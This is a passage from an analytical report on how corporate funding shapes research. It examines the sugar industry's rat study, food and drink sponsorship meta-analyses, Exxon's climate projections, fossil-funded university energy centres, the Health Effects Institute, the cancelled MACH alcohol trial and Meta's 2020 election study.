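The foundation's next step is harder to defend. It suspected that gut bacteria helped explain why sucrose (ordinary sugar) and starch seemed to affect blood fats differently. From 1968 it paid W. F. R. Pover of the University of Birmingham $29,304 to study the question in rats. *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017) reconstructs what happened to this study, known as Project 259.

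Pover used rats raised without gut bacteria. In August 1970 he reported that a high-sugar diet had sharply lowered their triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. He planned to give the same rats normal gut bacteria and feed them sugar again. A rise in their triglycerides would show that bacteria turned sugar into something that raised blood fats. He needed funding for about 12 weeks longer than the foundation had approved.

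In September the foundation's head of research, John Hickson, told industry executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation did not extend the funding, and Kearns and colleagues could not find any published results. Yet an internal report from 1974 shows that the foundation took the findings seriously. The report said that triglycerides had increased in sucrose-fed rats with normal bacteria.

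An earlier part of the project had also hinted at a link between sugar and bladder cancer. The urine of rats on sugar contained less of a substance that blocks the enzyme beta-glucuronidase than the urine of rats on an ordinary diet, and other researchers had linked that enzyme to bladder cancer. The subject was already sensitive. In October 1969 American regulators had removed cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar, from their list of safe ingredients because rats fed large amounts had developed bladder tumours.

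Kearns and colleagues think the foundation probably stopped the study because its results threatened the industry. The timing makes this plausible, but the scientific evidence against sugar was weak. Nobody had reported that sugar gave these rats cancer. The ordinary diet contained cereals, soybean, fish meal and yeast, so it differed from the sugar diet in many ways, and Pover had not yet fed the germ-free rats the starch diet that would have made a fairer comparison. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know why the results were never published. Pover may have failed to find other funding, or finished the work but been unable to publish it.

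Whatever the reason, the foundation did not need a veto over publication, because it could end a study before it produced a paper. Coca-Cola had the same power under some of its later contracts.

### Sponsored studies of food and drink

Historical cases don't show how common such influence is, so several groups have compared large numbers of food studies. *Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) examined 206 articles on soft drinks, juice and milk. Two of the researchers judged each article's conclusions without knowing who had funded it, and another classified the sponsors without seeing the conclusions.

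*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007), a commentary on the results, gives the figures for studies that tested a drink on people or human tissue. None of the 16 studies funded entirely by industry reached an unfavourable conclusion, compared with seven of the other 19. Across all types of article, the odds ratio for a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion was 7.61, but the confidence interval ran from 1.27 to 45.73, so the true effect could be modest or very large.

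Lesser and colleagues could not tell whether sponsors had influenced the studies or had simply picked promising ones. A dairy company, for example, might pay for research on milk and bones while a public funder pays for research on soft drinks and obesity. The dairy company's studies would then be more favourable to the product even if everyone did honest work. Lesser and colleagues did find that every article funded entirely by industry was about a product in which the sponsor had a stake. Some of these products belonged to competitors, so unfavourable findings would help the sponsor.

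This explanation is less convincing when all the authors address the same question. *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. One review reached separate conclusions for adults and children, giving 18 conclusions. Ten of the 12 conclusions by authors with no conflict of interest with food companies supported a link. Five of the six by authors with a conflict called the evidence insufficient or inconclusive. Conclusions by authors with conflicts were therefore five times as likely not to support a link (confidence interval 1.29 to 19.34).

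The difference does not by itself show which group was wrong. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues argue that the reviews with industry ties were wrong, because the best later trials in children supported a link. But they do not want to exclude companies from nutrition research, and they agree with others that the literature would be poorer without them.

Evidence from the wider field of nutrition is less clear. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) pooled eight reports covering 340 studies. Sponsored studies were 1.31 times as likely to have favourable conclusions, with a confidence interval of 0.99 to 1.72, so the result just missed statistical significance. The estimate is almost the same as the Cochrane review's figure of 1.34 for conclusions in drug and device studies. The result therefore does not show that food research has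 less of a problem than drug research, although it is sometimes read that way. The main difference is that the Cochrane review had more data, which made its estimate more certain.

The bigger gap is that only three of the 12 reports Chartres and colleagues found had looked at the studies' results. Two found no link between sponsorship and statistical significance, and the third found that industry-funded studies reported smaller harms from soft drinks. Bero explains in the University of Sydney's *Full extent of bias into food industry research remains unknown* (2016) that the gap matters because people who write systematic reviews and dietary guidelines use studies' results and ignore their conclusions.

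Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether industry involvement is linked to favourable findings. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* looked at ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. Findings favoured the food industry in 55.6% of articles with industry involvement and in only 9.7% of a sample of the others, but the two groups had similar shares of unfavourable findings. Many of the other articles may have been on subjects that no company cared about, which would make them a poor comparison. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported just 3.2% more positive findings. *Effects of Dairy Intake on Markers of Cardiometabolic Health in Adults* cites a recent systematic review that found no clear link between industry ties and favourable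 results or conclusions.

The associations are strongest for soft drinks and tobacco, where companies were defending a product against evidence of harm. A company that funds routine work on cereal or vitamins has less to lose from an honest answer, so an average across all nutrition research may hide a serious problem in a few disputed areas.

### Why registration and publication rules miss the choice of question

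Preregistration would have made the missing results of Project 259 easier to notice, but it would have done nothing about the Center's research on other pollutants. Research on damp homes would have been just as useful to the tobacco companies even if the scientists had registered every measure in advance, followed the plan exactly and published all their results under a contract that gave them complete freedom.

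These rules apply only to studies that someone has decided to do. If nobody will fund a study of second-hand smoke, registers and publication guarantees cannot cover it, and systematic reviewers cannot include it.

Outsiders can look for this kind of influence by comparing the subjects that companies fund with those that others fund. The survey in which food companies funded four times as many projects on inactivity as on highly processed food is one example. But *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (2017) found no significant difference in topics between industry-funded and other cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Few of the studies disclosed any food industry funding, so a real difference would have been easy to miss. Even when a difference is clear, it is hard to prove that anything is wrong, because nobody knows the right number of studies on each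 subject and companies have good reasons to study what they know best.

Independent advisers can protect the choice of research questions only if, besides choosing projects, they decide which subjects the programme covers and control all of its money. The Council and the Center both had respected scientific advisers, but the companies got around them by keeping a separate budget for the studies that lawyers or executives wanted.

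## Oil and gas companies and university energy research

Oil companies, like tobacco companies, have studied the harm their products do and have paid outsiders for research. Exxon's own climate research was accurate, but the company's public statements contradicted it. Oil and gas companies also fund universities, and researchers still disagree about whether the funding affects what the universities publish.

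### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015, journalists uncovered internal documents showing that Exxon scientists had warned executives about global warming since at least 1977. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the accuracy of the scientists' forecasts. It examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers from Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil. Twelve of these, dated 1977 to 2003, contained 16 temperature projections. Exxon's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

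Supran and colleagues digitized each graph and compared the projected warming per decade with the measured warming, in most cases up to 2019. A projection can fail this test because its climate model is poor, or because carbon dioxide rose faster or more slowly than assumed. A second test therefore compared projected and measured warming for a given increase in the heating effect of greenhouse gases. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observations included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Between 63% and 83% were accurate, depending on the test and on whether several projections from one graph count separately.

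Vague projections pass such tests more easily, because a wide margin of error is more likely to include the truth. Supran and colleagues therefore calculated a skill score, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does worse than the no-warming forecast scores below zero. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, and 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007 averaged 69%. Average projected warming was also nearly the same, at 0.20°C per decade for Exxon and 0.19°C for the academic and government projections.

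ExxonMobil's public statements were very different. An internal memo from 1988 proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Company scientists had estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable around 2000, give or take five years, and the UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. Yet in 2004 ExxonMobil still said that uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role. Exxon had projected in 1982 that the climate would be 1.3°C warmer at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450. But in 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between those two levels, because the models "simply are not that good".

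ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. When the study appeared, a spokesman said that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, so the company did not keep all of this work secret. Two of the study's three authors had also given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies. This involvement matters little for the projections, because anyone can compare a graph with the temperature record. It could matter more for the choice of quotations, but the same two authors had analysed the company's communications more systematically in 2017 and found that most of the public communications promoted doubt.

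Preregistration and publication guarantees would have done little here, because the research was sound and Exxon published some of it. The public needed a way to compare the company's internal conclusions with its public claims, and got one only when the internal documents came out decades later.

### The tone of university energy centres

*A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) cites an investigation which found that 60 British universities accepted at least €170 million from fossil fuel companies between 2016 and 2023. Some energy companies also fund university policy centres, whose reports reach legislators and are mostly not peer reviewed.

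*Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* (Almond, Du and Papp, 2022) studied 26 university energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. It classified the centres by their main donors, as far as public information allowed. Centres at Columbia, MIT and Stanford had received particularly large donations from the oil and gas industry.

The researchers then ran 1,168,194 sentences from reports through VADER, a program that uses a list of words with positive or negative scores. VADER adds up the scores of the words in a sentence and converts the total to a number between −1 and 1. Using these numbers, the researchers could compare sentences that mention natural gas with sentences that mention solar, wind or hydroelectric power.

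Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more positively about gas than about renewables such as wind and hydropower. Centres that depended less on this money wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. VADER's sentiment scores have no obvious unit, which makes the size of the difference hard to judge, but the fossil-funded centres were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes it. MIT denied that funders influenced its work, according to Gizmodo.

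The most detailed criticism comes from Jason Bordoff, who directs the Columbia centre, and his colleague Geoffrey Heal. (Almond is also a professor at Columbia.) Their *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025) points out that VADER scores the whole sentence and not its attitude to gas. When they tested "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas", VADER gave it a strongly positive 0.735.

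Another problem is that VADER counts the word "natural" as positive even in "natural gas". In that sentence, "happy" adds 2.7 points, "natural" adds 1.5, and the other words add nothing. The program converts a total of *x* points into a score of *x* / √(*x*² + 15), so 4.2 points become 0.735. The word "natural" alone produces a score of 0.36, which is why VADER gave a positive rating even to a plain statement that about half of buildings use natural gas for heating.

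Every centre gets this bonus when it mentions natural gas, so it can't explain why one centre's sentences about gas score higher than another's. But it can make gas look better than wind or hydropower within the same centre. The differences between centres are therefore more reliable than the finding that fossil-funded centres prefer gas to renewables.

Bordoff and Heal also found that about a third of the 1,556 "sentences" about natural gas from their own centre at Columbia were scraps of tables, page headers and other stray text. When they used ChatGPT to classify the same items by attitude to gas, it rated 24% as positive, 65% as neutral and 11% as negative, whereas VADER had rated 68% as positive. VADER's ratings therefore probably make the reports look more positive than they are. But this check covered only the Columbia centre, and the gap between centres could remain if ChatGPT also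 rated fewer sentences from the other centres as positive.

A more serious objection is that the centres study different subjects. The Columbia centre writes about energy markets and geopolitics, while many of the others focus on climate and sustainability. A report on whether Europe can secure enough gas will use different words from a report on emissions, whoever pays for it. A fairer test would compare reports on the same question, as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs.

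The results for oil also raise a problem for the study. In *Comments on Almond et al*, submitted to the journal, Bordoff and Heal note that the fossil-funded centres were less favourable to oil than the other centres, although most of the companies involved earn far more from oil than from gas. This makes little sense if the companies were buying general goodwill, but it could make sense if they mainly wanted support for gas. Opperman (2025) reports in *Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative and BP End 25-Year Partnership* that documents released in 2024 showed BP wanted to present gas "as a friend to renewables", and that one idea was to pay for research at Princeton and Imperial College London. The documents are evidence of a motive, but they do not show that the money changed any research.

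Finally, a report can be favourable to gas without being wrong. Gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal when it burns, but leaks of methane, its main ingredient, cancel some of the benefit. Later, more accurate estimates of those leaks made gas look worse, so a favourable report from 2010 may have been reasonable at the time. To show that funded centres make more mistakes, researchers would have to check specific claims against later facts, as Supran and colleagues did with Exxon's projections. They could check the centres' forecasts of gas demand or the price of solar power, for example.

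### Selection or influence

Even if the difference in tone is real, oil and gas companies may simply fund centres that already agree with them. Almond and colleagues acknowledge that their study provides no evidence about what causes the difference. The end of BP's 25-year partnership with Princeton's Carbon Mitigation Initiative shows that agreement can matter to both sides. Researchers there decided how to spend BP's money, but Stephen Pacala, the programme's director, told Opperman that the partnership stopped making sense because BP was no longer ahead of its competitors in preparing for a future without emissions. The two sides agreed to end it in 2025.

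Almond found that reports and tweets from fossil-funded centres were more positive when they mentioned the companies that funded them. This seems to point towards influence, because a centre that simply liked gas would have no obvious reason to prefer its own donors to other gas companies. But VADER would also give a high score to a sentence that thanked a donor for its generous support. It gave 0.89 to a title page with acknowledgements in one Columbia report, so the comparison would need to exclude acknowledgements.

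The best way to separate selection from influence would be to follow centres over time. Suppose a centre's sentences about gas score 0.3 on average in the five years before its first grant from an oil company. If the average stays at 0.3 afterwards, the company probably chose a centre that was already friendly. If it rises to 0.4 while the averages of similar centres without new grants don't change, influence becomes more likely. Researchers would also need to check whether the centre hired new people, because a grant can bring in staff with different views even if no existing researcher changes theirs.

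This requires the dates and sizes of donations, which Almond and colleagues found even harder to obtain than donors' names. There is also little other research to draw on. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a review of thousands of articles on industry funding of research, only a handful of which dealt with oil and gas companies. The review found a pattern of industry influence, but there is far less evidence than for drug trials.

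Selection would still matter even if it were the whole explanation. The money would help friendly centres grow, as in the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe, and legislators might hear those centres' views more often than the views of centres without such donors.

### Disclosure at Columbia

Only 23% of the reports that the Columbia, MIT and Stanford centres published from 2009 to 2020 acknowledged their funding, according to Almond and colleagues. They want universities to disclose the amount and dates of each donation and any conditions, such as a company's right to review reports in advance.

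Columbia chose disclosure of fossil fuel funding over a ban on it. In June 2026, a faculty committee recommended that the university keep accepting the money, because researchers' freedom to seek funding is part of academic freedom. Fossil fuel companies provide 0.1% of sponsored research funding and about 3% of gifts for research and other academic work, according to the committee's report (Columbia University, 2026). The share varies widely between departments, and Bordoff's centre gets about 15% of its money from these companies.

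The committee considered general gifts riskier than grants for particular projects. Columbia reviews each sponsored project for conflicts of interest, and the resulting papers usually name the sponsor. When a centre puts gifts into a common pool, nobody can tell which report a company paid for. The committee therefore wants Bordoff's centre to state on its home page that it takes fossil fuel money, and to link every paper to a list of donors. The centre already publishes a list of all its donors, so these changes would mainly make the information easier to find.

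The committee's chairs said they had found "no conclusive evidence of undue influence", according to Columbia University's *Report Upholds Values of Academic Freedom and Recommends Additional Transparency* (2026). This is weak reassurance, because the committee relied mainly on interviews, university records and existing studies, and took no position on the dispute over Almond's methods.

### Princeton's ban and its reversal

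In September 2022, Princeton cut financial ties with 90 companies in thermal coal and tar sands, the most polluting parts of the industry, under a policy it calls dissociation. The list included ExxonMobil, which was funding research there. Princeton had received $26 million in research money from fossil fuel companies over the previous five years, according to The Nation's *Princeton Activists Just Won a Historic Victory for Climate Research*. Princeton University (2022) promised a new energy research fund, partly to replace the funding researchers would lose.

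| Date | Research money | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Ban on money from the listed companies | Sale of all shares in listed fossil fuel companies, including oil and gas |
| October 2024 | Listed companies may fund projects with environmental benefits | Unchanged |
| June 2026 | Unchanged | Oil and gas investments allowed again; coal and tar sands still excluded |

*Princeton University to allow research grants from fossil fuel companies* (Brinded, 2024) reports that Princeton said in 2024 that the ban had a "disparate and unfair impact across our faculty". Companies on the list can now pay for research that aims to reduce the environmental harm from carbon emissions, if the researchers are free to publish. They can give grants for specific projects but not general gifts, a rule that fits the Columbia committee's view of where the risk lies.

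Researchers had complained about disrupted work more than about lost money. Sankaran Sundaresan, a chemical engineer who has worked with ExxonMobil for over 30 years, said that the ban had set back several projects, including one on making ammonia. He told The Daily Princetonian that companies had never restricted what he could say and that he had published every part of his work (*Energy researchers report surprise, enthusiasm at reinstated fossil fuel funding*, 2024). This is useful evidence about publication, but it does not show whether the companies influenced which projects he took on.

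A company can meet Princeton's new condition and still steer researchers towards the climate solutions that suit it best. Carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide before it reaches the air or removes it afterwards, clearly qualifies as research with an environmental benefit. Critics say companies promote it because it lets them keep selling oil and gas, while many energy researchers think the world will need it. An opinion column in The Daily Princetonian (2024) also complained that faculty would review projects without public criteria and that the university would no longer publish the companies' names.

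The policy remains in place. *Princeton Reverses Course on Fossil Fuel Divestment* (Tomlinson and Bonette, 2026) reports that the list of companies had grown to more than 1,700 by January 2026. The June 2026 change to the endowment reversed a wider sale of oil and gas shares that the endowment's managers had made voluntarily.

Few other universities have gone as far. Cambridge temporarily stopped taking donations from fossil fuel companies in March 2024, after an independent report warned of a "high reputational risk". Ceccon and colleagues describe it as the only British university to have cut such ties. After a committee considered the question, Stanford placed no restrictions on the money, citing a possible "inhibiting effect" on academic freedom (Stanford University, 2024).

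Nobody seems to have evaluated whether any of these policies changed the research. Princeton's ban offers an unusual chance to find out, because the trustees imposed it and neither the companies nor the researchers chose when the money would stop. BP was not on the list and kept paying, so someone could compare the work of groups that lost ExxonMobil's money with that of groups that kept BP's, before and after 2022. The comparison might detect only a large effect, because it would include only a few groups and the full ban lasted just two years.

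## The Health Effects Institute and funding shared with government

In 1980 the American motor industry and its regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit that takes money from both and funds research on how air pollution affects health. HEI was an attempt to put an independent organisation between funders and researchers, whereas universities that take money from fossil fuel companies have to guard against the companies' influence themselves.

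### Why both sides agreed to pay

In the 1970s the EPA and carmakers argued constantly about the science behind emission limits. In 1977 Congress told the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part that it found to threaten public health, and required manufacturers to prove that theirs did not. The companies now had to produce research that the EPA had little reason to trust. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded leaders on both sides to pay for an independent institute together. Terry Keating of the EPA tells this story in a chapter of Guston, Clark and colleagues' *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2000). (Powers is one of the report's authors, so this is partly an insiders' account.)

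Carmakers and the EPA each paid about $3 million a year. Carmakers stood to gain from evidence that exhaust was fairly harmless, while the EPA had pollution limits to defend, so each had a reason to object if the other interfered with the research.

### Who makes the decisions

The EPA's administrator and the industry must both agree on the members of HEI's board, and nobody who currently works for a funder can serve on it. Greenbaum (2012) described these rules to Congress in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*, when he was HEI's president. The board appoints two scientific committees without the funders' approval, according to HEI's slides. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, whose reputation gave the new institute immediate credibility.

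Funders of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can influence which subjects it studies, but not which scientists study them. According to HEI's *Conflict of Interest Policies*, the Research Committee asks funders what they need to know and lets them comment on a draft call for proposals, but funders cannot apply for the money or help choose who receives it. Outside experts score the proposals, the committee selects the projects, and the board checks that the process was fair.

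A separate Review Committee judges the finished work. Its members have no part in choosing or supervising studies, because people who picked a project and advised it for three years may be reluctant to admit that it went wrong. The committee writes a commentary on each study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the researchers' report. The researchers can object to a draft of the commentary but cannot veto it.

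HEI's contracts require a full final report that includes any findings of no effect. The contracts also let HEI obtain all the data and publish them itself, so researchers cannot easily withhold a disappointing result. Greenbaum told Congress that HEI publishes all its results, but its *HEI Research and Review Processes* (2015) allows an exception. If the Review Committee decides that flawed methods have made a study impossible to interpret, HEI does not publish the report, but lists it on its website and sends it to anyone who asks, with a short explanation.

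The Research Committee can also end a study that is going badly, but HEI's funders cannot. Sponsors who have this power can abuse it, as the sugar industry may have done with its rat study.

The separation is incomplete. Funders' employees may join laboratory visits if they have the best expertise, and may serve as outside reviewers of HEI's special reports on the scientific literature.

### The reanalysis of the particle studies

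HEI's best-known project rechecked two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger American Cancer Society study had both found higher death rates in more polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these results to set its first limits on fine particles. Industry representatives and members of Congress questioned the findings and demanded the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society had promised participants confidentiality, so they asked HEI to organise an independent check.

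HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts, who reviewed 13 applicants and chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski. The panel looked for conflicts of interest on both sides of the dispute, such as advocacy for or against the new limits, close collaboration with the original researchers, or helping to write the EPA's scientific assessment. HEI presented the analysis plan for public comment in April 1998.

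A written agreement governed access to the data. Harvard and the Cancer Society kept ownership, and Krewski's team worked on a secure computer system and had to return or destroy its copies afterwards. HEI's reviewers could see the data under confidentiality agreements. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the results, but they took no part in the reanalysis.

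Auditors first compared a sample of the data with the original records. They found a few errors, none of which made much difference. Krewski's team then repeated the original calculations, with the results given in the Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000):

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the study | 8,111 | 552,138 |
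| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap between most and least polluted city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Extra deaths across that gap, original study | 26% | 17% |
| Extra deaths across that gap, reanalysis | 28% | 18% |

The two studies agree less closely than these percentages suggest, because each percentage covers a different gap in pollution. If risk rises by the same proportion with each extra microgram, the reanalysis implies about 14% more deaths for every 10 micrograms in the Six Cities data, but only about 7% in the Cancer Society data. The replication showed that the original researchers had calculated correctly, but not which estimate was closer to the truth or whether particles caused the deaths.

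The second stage tested other explanations for the pattern, including critics' suggestion that smoking or inactive lifestyles might account for it. Adding physical activity, lung function and marital status to the analysis changed the results little. The team could not audit the Cancer Society's air measurements, so it built a new set from historical records and got essentially the same result.

Some of the tests weakened the findings. Neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, so they are not fully independent evidence. The link between fine particles and death rates shrank when the team allowed for this, and shrank again when it added sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, to the analysis. In the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team accounted for the decline in pollution during the study, but it remained statistically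 significant. HEI's reviewers warned that the adjustment for neighbouring cities might have been too strong for pollutants that spread over whole regions, as fine particles do. They agreed with Krewski's team that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

This was a good result for HEI because the reanalysis confirmed the central finding without protecting it from criticism. Later work also supported the link, including a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society's participants that HEI published in 2009. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* describes a 2017 study of Medicare records that found extra deaths even below the legal limit. But the reanalysis did not end the political argument. Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA at the time of the Medicare study, again complained about "secret science".

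### Slowness and a missed error

The reanalysis took about three years, from Harvard's request in April 1997 to publication in July 2000, although HEI had intended it to inform the EPA's next review of the limits, not the 1997 decision. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences had found that HEI's research was high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. HEI responded by broadening its board and the range of pollution it studied. It later began asking researchers for shorter reports, with details in online appendices. Some delay is unavoidable because outside reviewers, a committee and sometimes auditors must examine each report.

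Careful review did not catch a problem in the statistical model behind most studies of daily pollution and deaths, including a major one that HEI had funded. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found the problem in 2002. Slides from the University of Toronto include a comment that the error "went unchecked for years, despite significant statistical expertise in all the groups". According to the same slides, policymakers had given the study extra weight because of HEI's reputation. HEI published revised analyses of its own study and others, with commentaries by special panels. That was the right response, but when a trusted reviewer misses a mistake, its reputation can make the mistake more influential.

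A more basic criticism is that HEI depends on organisations with an interest in its findings. HEI replies that its funders have no formal power once they have agreed on the board. Greenbaum also argued against excluding scientists just because industry or the EPA had once paid them, since this would disqualify some of the best experts. These answers are reasonable, but they describe procedures. A stronger answer would compare HEI's studies with others on the same question, as Oostrom did for drug trials.

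### Funding and standing in 2025 and 2026

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) no longer draws its income evenly from government and industry. The *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists the EPA and 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors of its research programme. In the year to June 2025, EPA grants for air pollution research fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for HEI's research on energy, mostly on oil and gas extraction, up from $2.4 million. The EPA still supplied 56% of HEI's total income, but most of that money went to energy research. Funders can decide which programme grows even when independent committees protect the choice of studies within it.

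HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year. The shortfall came entirely from money that donors had set aside for particular purposes, and HEI may simply have been spending some of that money as planned.

In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI a further $15 million over five years, according to the federal grants listing on HigherGov. That is $3 million a year, the same as the EPA's original share without adjusting for decades of inflation. The listing links the grant to the Trump administration's goals of clean air, "American energy dominance" and protecting car industry jobs. This doesn't show that anyone has influenced the research. But HEI's design relies on the EPA and the companies having different aims, so it would offer less protection if the EPA came to share the industry's.

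The EPA will also stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets pollution limits, according to Feldscher (2026). Future funding is uncertain too. The president requested $4.2 billion for the whole EPA in 2027, less than half of the $8.8 billion in Congress's spending bill for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). HEI continues to work normally for now. It published eight reports from its main programme in 2025 and has a research plan that runs to 2030.

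### The alcohol trial that officials sold to the industry

The Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial (MACH) also combined public and company money, but it failed to keep the companies separate from the research. Many studies had found less heart disease among moderate drinkers than among people who don't drink, but the two groups differ in many other ways, so a large randomised trial could have been valuable. The National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), expected to contribute $20 million over ten years, and five alcohol companies were to provide about $67 million.

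The companies paid through a foundation that raises private money for the NIH, an arrangement that was supposed to keep them away from the research. But in March 2018, the New York Times reported that the lead investigator, Kenneth Mukamal, and his collaborators had courted the industry directly in 2013 and 2014. According to Medical Brief, scientists told alcohol executives that the trial was "a unique opportunity to show that moderate alcohol consumption is safe".

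An NIH working group found that officials, industry representatives and outside researchers, including Mukamal, had often emailed one another before the foundation became involved and before the NIH invited applications for the trial. Several officials also hid key facts from colleagues and the foundation, according to Healio (2018), so the foundation could not protect the trial from conversations it did not know about.

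The working group concluded that these contacts appeared to have biased the trial's premise towards finding a benefit. Two NIH experts found that the trial had too few participants and too short a follow-up to detect harms such as cancer. Its main measures did not include heart failure, which heavy drinking can cause. Movendi International, a group that campaigns against harm from alcohol, reported these findings in *NIH Shuts Down Controversial Alcohol Study, Citing Improper Ties To Alcohol Industry*. Preregistration would have recorded these design choices but not corrected them.

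The NIH suspended the trial in May 2018 and cancelled it in June, months after it had enrolled its first patients. By then the trial had cost $11.8 million in private money and $4 million in public money, according to MDedge. It produced no results, so we can't know whether they would have favoured the companies. The working group objected that people would have had good reason to doubt the findings whatever they were.

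### Italy's compulsory levy

Alcohol companies could choose whether to pay for MACH, so the scientists who wanted the trial had a reason to make them promises. Italy removed that choice for drug companies. A 2003 law required them to pay 5% of what they spent promoting their products to doctors into a fund run by the Italian Medicines Agency, the national drug regulator. Part of the money paid for independent research, including clinical trials, through grants that researchers at public and nonprofit institutions competed for.

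Such a fund can pay for trials that a drug's maker would rather avoid, such as tests of whether patients do as well on a shorter, cheaper course of treatment. Companies cannot withdraw their money if they dislike the results. But a levy still depends on the government to collect it and keep issuing grants, and the income falls if companies spend less on promotion.

### Conditions for arm's-length funding

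An intermediary has to prevent private contact between funders and researchers, as well as keep their money separate. HEI's funders can say what they want to know, but they do so before anyone applies, and every applicant sees the same call. By contrast, MACH's future lead investigator discussed the trial with its sponsors before there was a competition. A rule against private contact would have to apply before a competition opens and cover officials as well as scientists.

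Public money is not enough by itself to protect a study from company influence. The NIH was paying for part of MACH, but some NIH officials wanted the trial to happen and needed the companies' money, so they had little reason to resist the companies' wishes. HEI was better protected because its two funders usually feared opposite kinds of bias. A fund supported only by companies that want the same answer would lack this protection, and a pooled AI safety fund paid for by AI developers could have the same problem.

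The intermediary also needs control over its whole budget. At the tobacco companies' Council, lawyers could fund projects without going through the scientific advisers. HEI prevents this by having its committees oversee its energy research as well as its main programme, though the EPA can still move its money between the two. Long grants or a compulsory levy make it harder for funders to withdraw suddenly. HEI's five-year grant gives it some security, but its funders can still decline to renew their support after an unwelcome result.

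## Meta's 2020 election study with outside academics

Carmakers help pay for the Health Effects Institute's research, but scientists can measure exhaust without a carmaker's permission. Social media is harder to study from outside because the company that runs a platform decides what users see and holds most of the records of what they do. In 2020 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) let outside academics run experiments on its users during the US presidential election. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes the project as the most notable case of a platform lending academics its experimental tools. The company also accepted several of the safeguards that medicine had taken decades to adopt, so the project is the closest earlier test of how those safeguards work at a technology company.

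### The agreement

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic team and chose 15 colleagues to join it. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, an organisation that gives academics access to Facebook data. Facebook (2020) set out the main terms when it announced the project. The academics gave more detail in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023).

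| | The academics | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Took no pay | Paid for the research and its own staff |
| Questions and designs | Proposed and chose them | Could reject a design on legal, privacy or practical grounds |
| Data | Could check code and results, but had no raw data on individuals | Held and handled the raw data |
| Analysis and text | Lead authors had the final say | Supplied co-authors |
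| Publication | Could publish any finding | Could review papers and remove confidential or personal information, but not block them |

The two sides also preregistered their hypotheses and analyses, but kept these plans private until each paper came out. This made the plans less useful than entries in a drug-trial register, because outsiders can't tell that a study is missing if they have never seen its plan. Meta partly made up for this by saying how many papers to expect.

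Facebook invited Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He watched about 350 online meetings, held 41 interviews with members of the two research teams, and read emails, drafts and journal reviews. None of the drug, food or energy studies described so far had such an observer.

### From a ranked feed to a chronological one

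Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to decide which posts appear at the top of a user's feed. Critics suspect this ranking promotes divisive posts and makes people more politically polarised, and some have proposed showing the newest posts first instead. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea.

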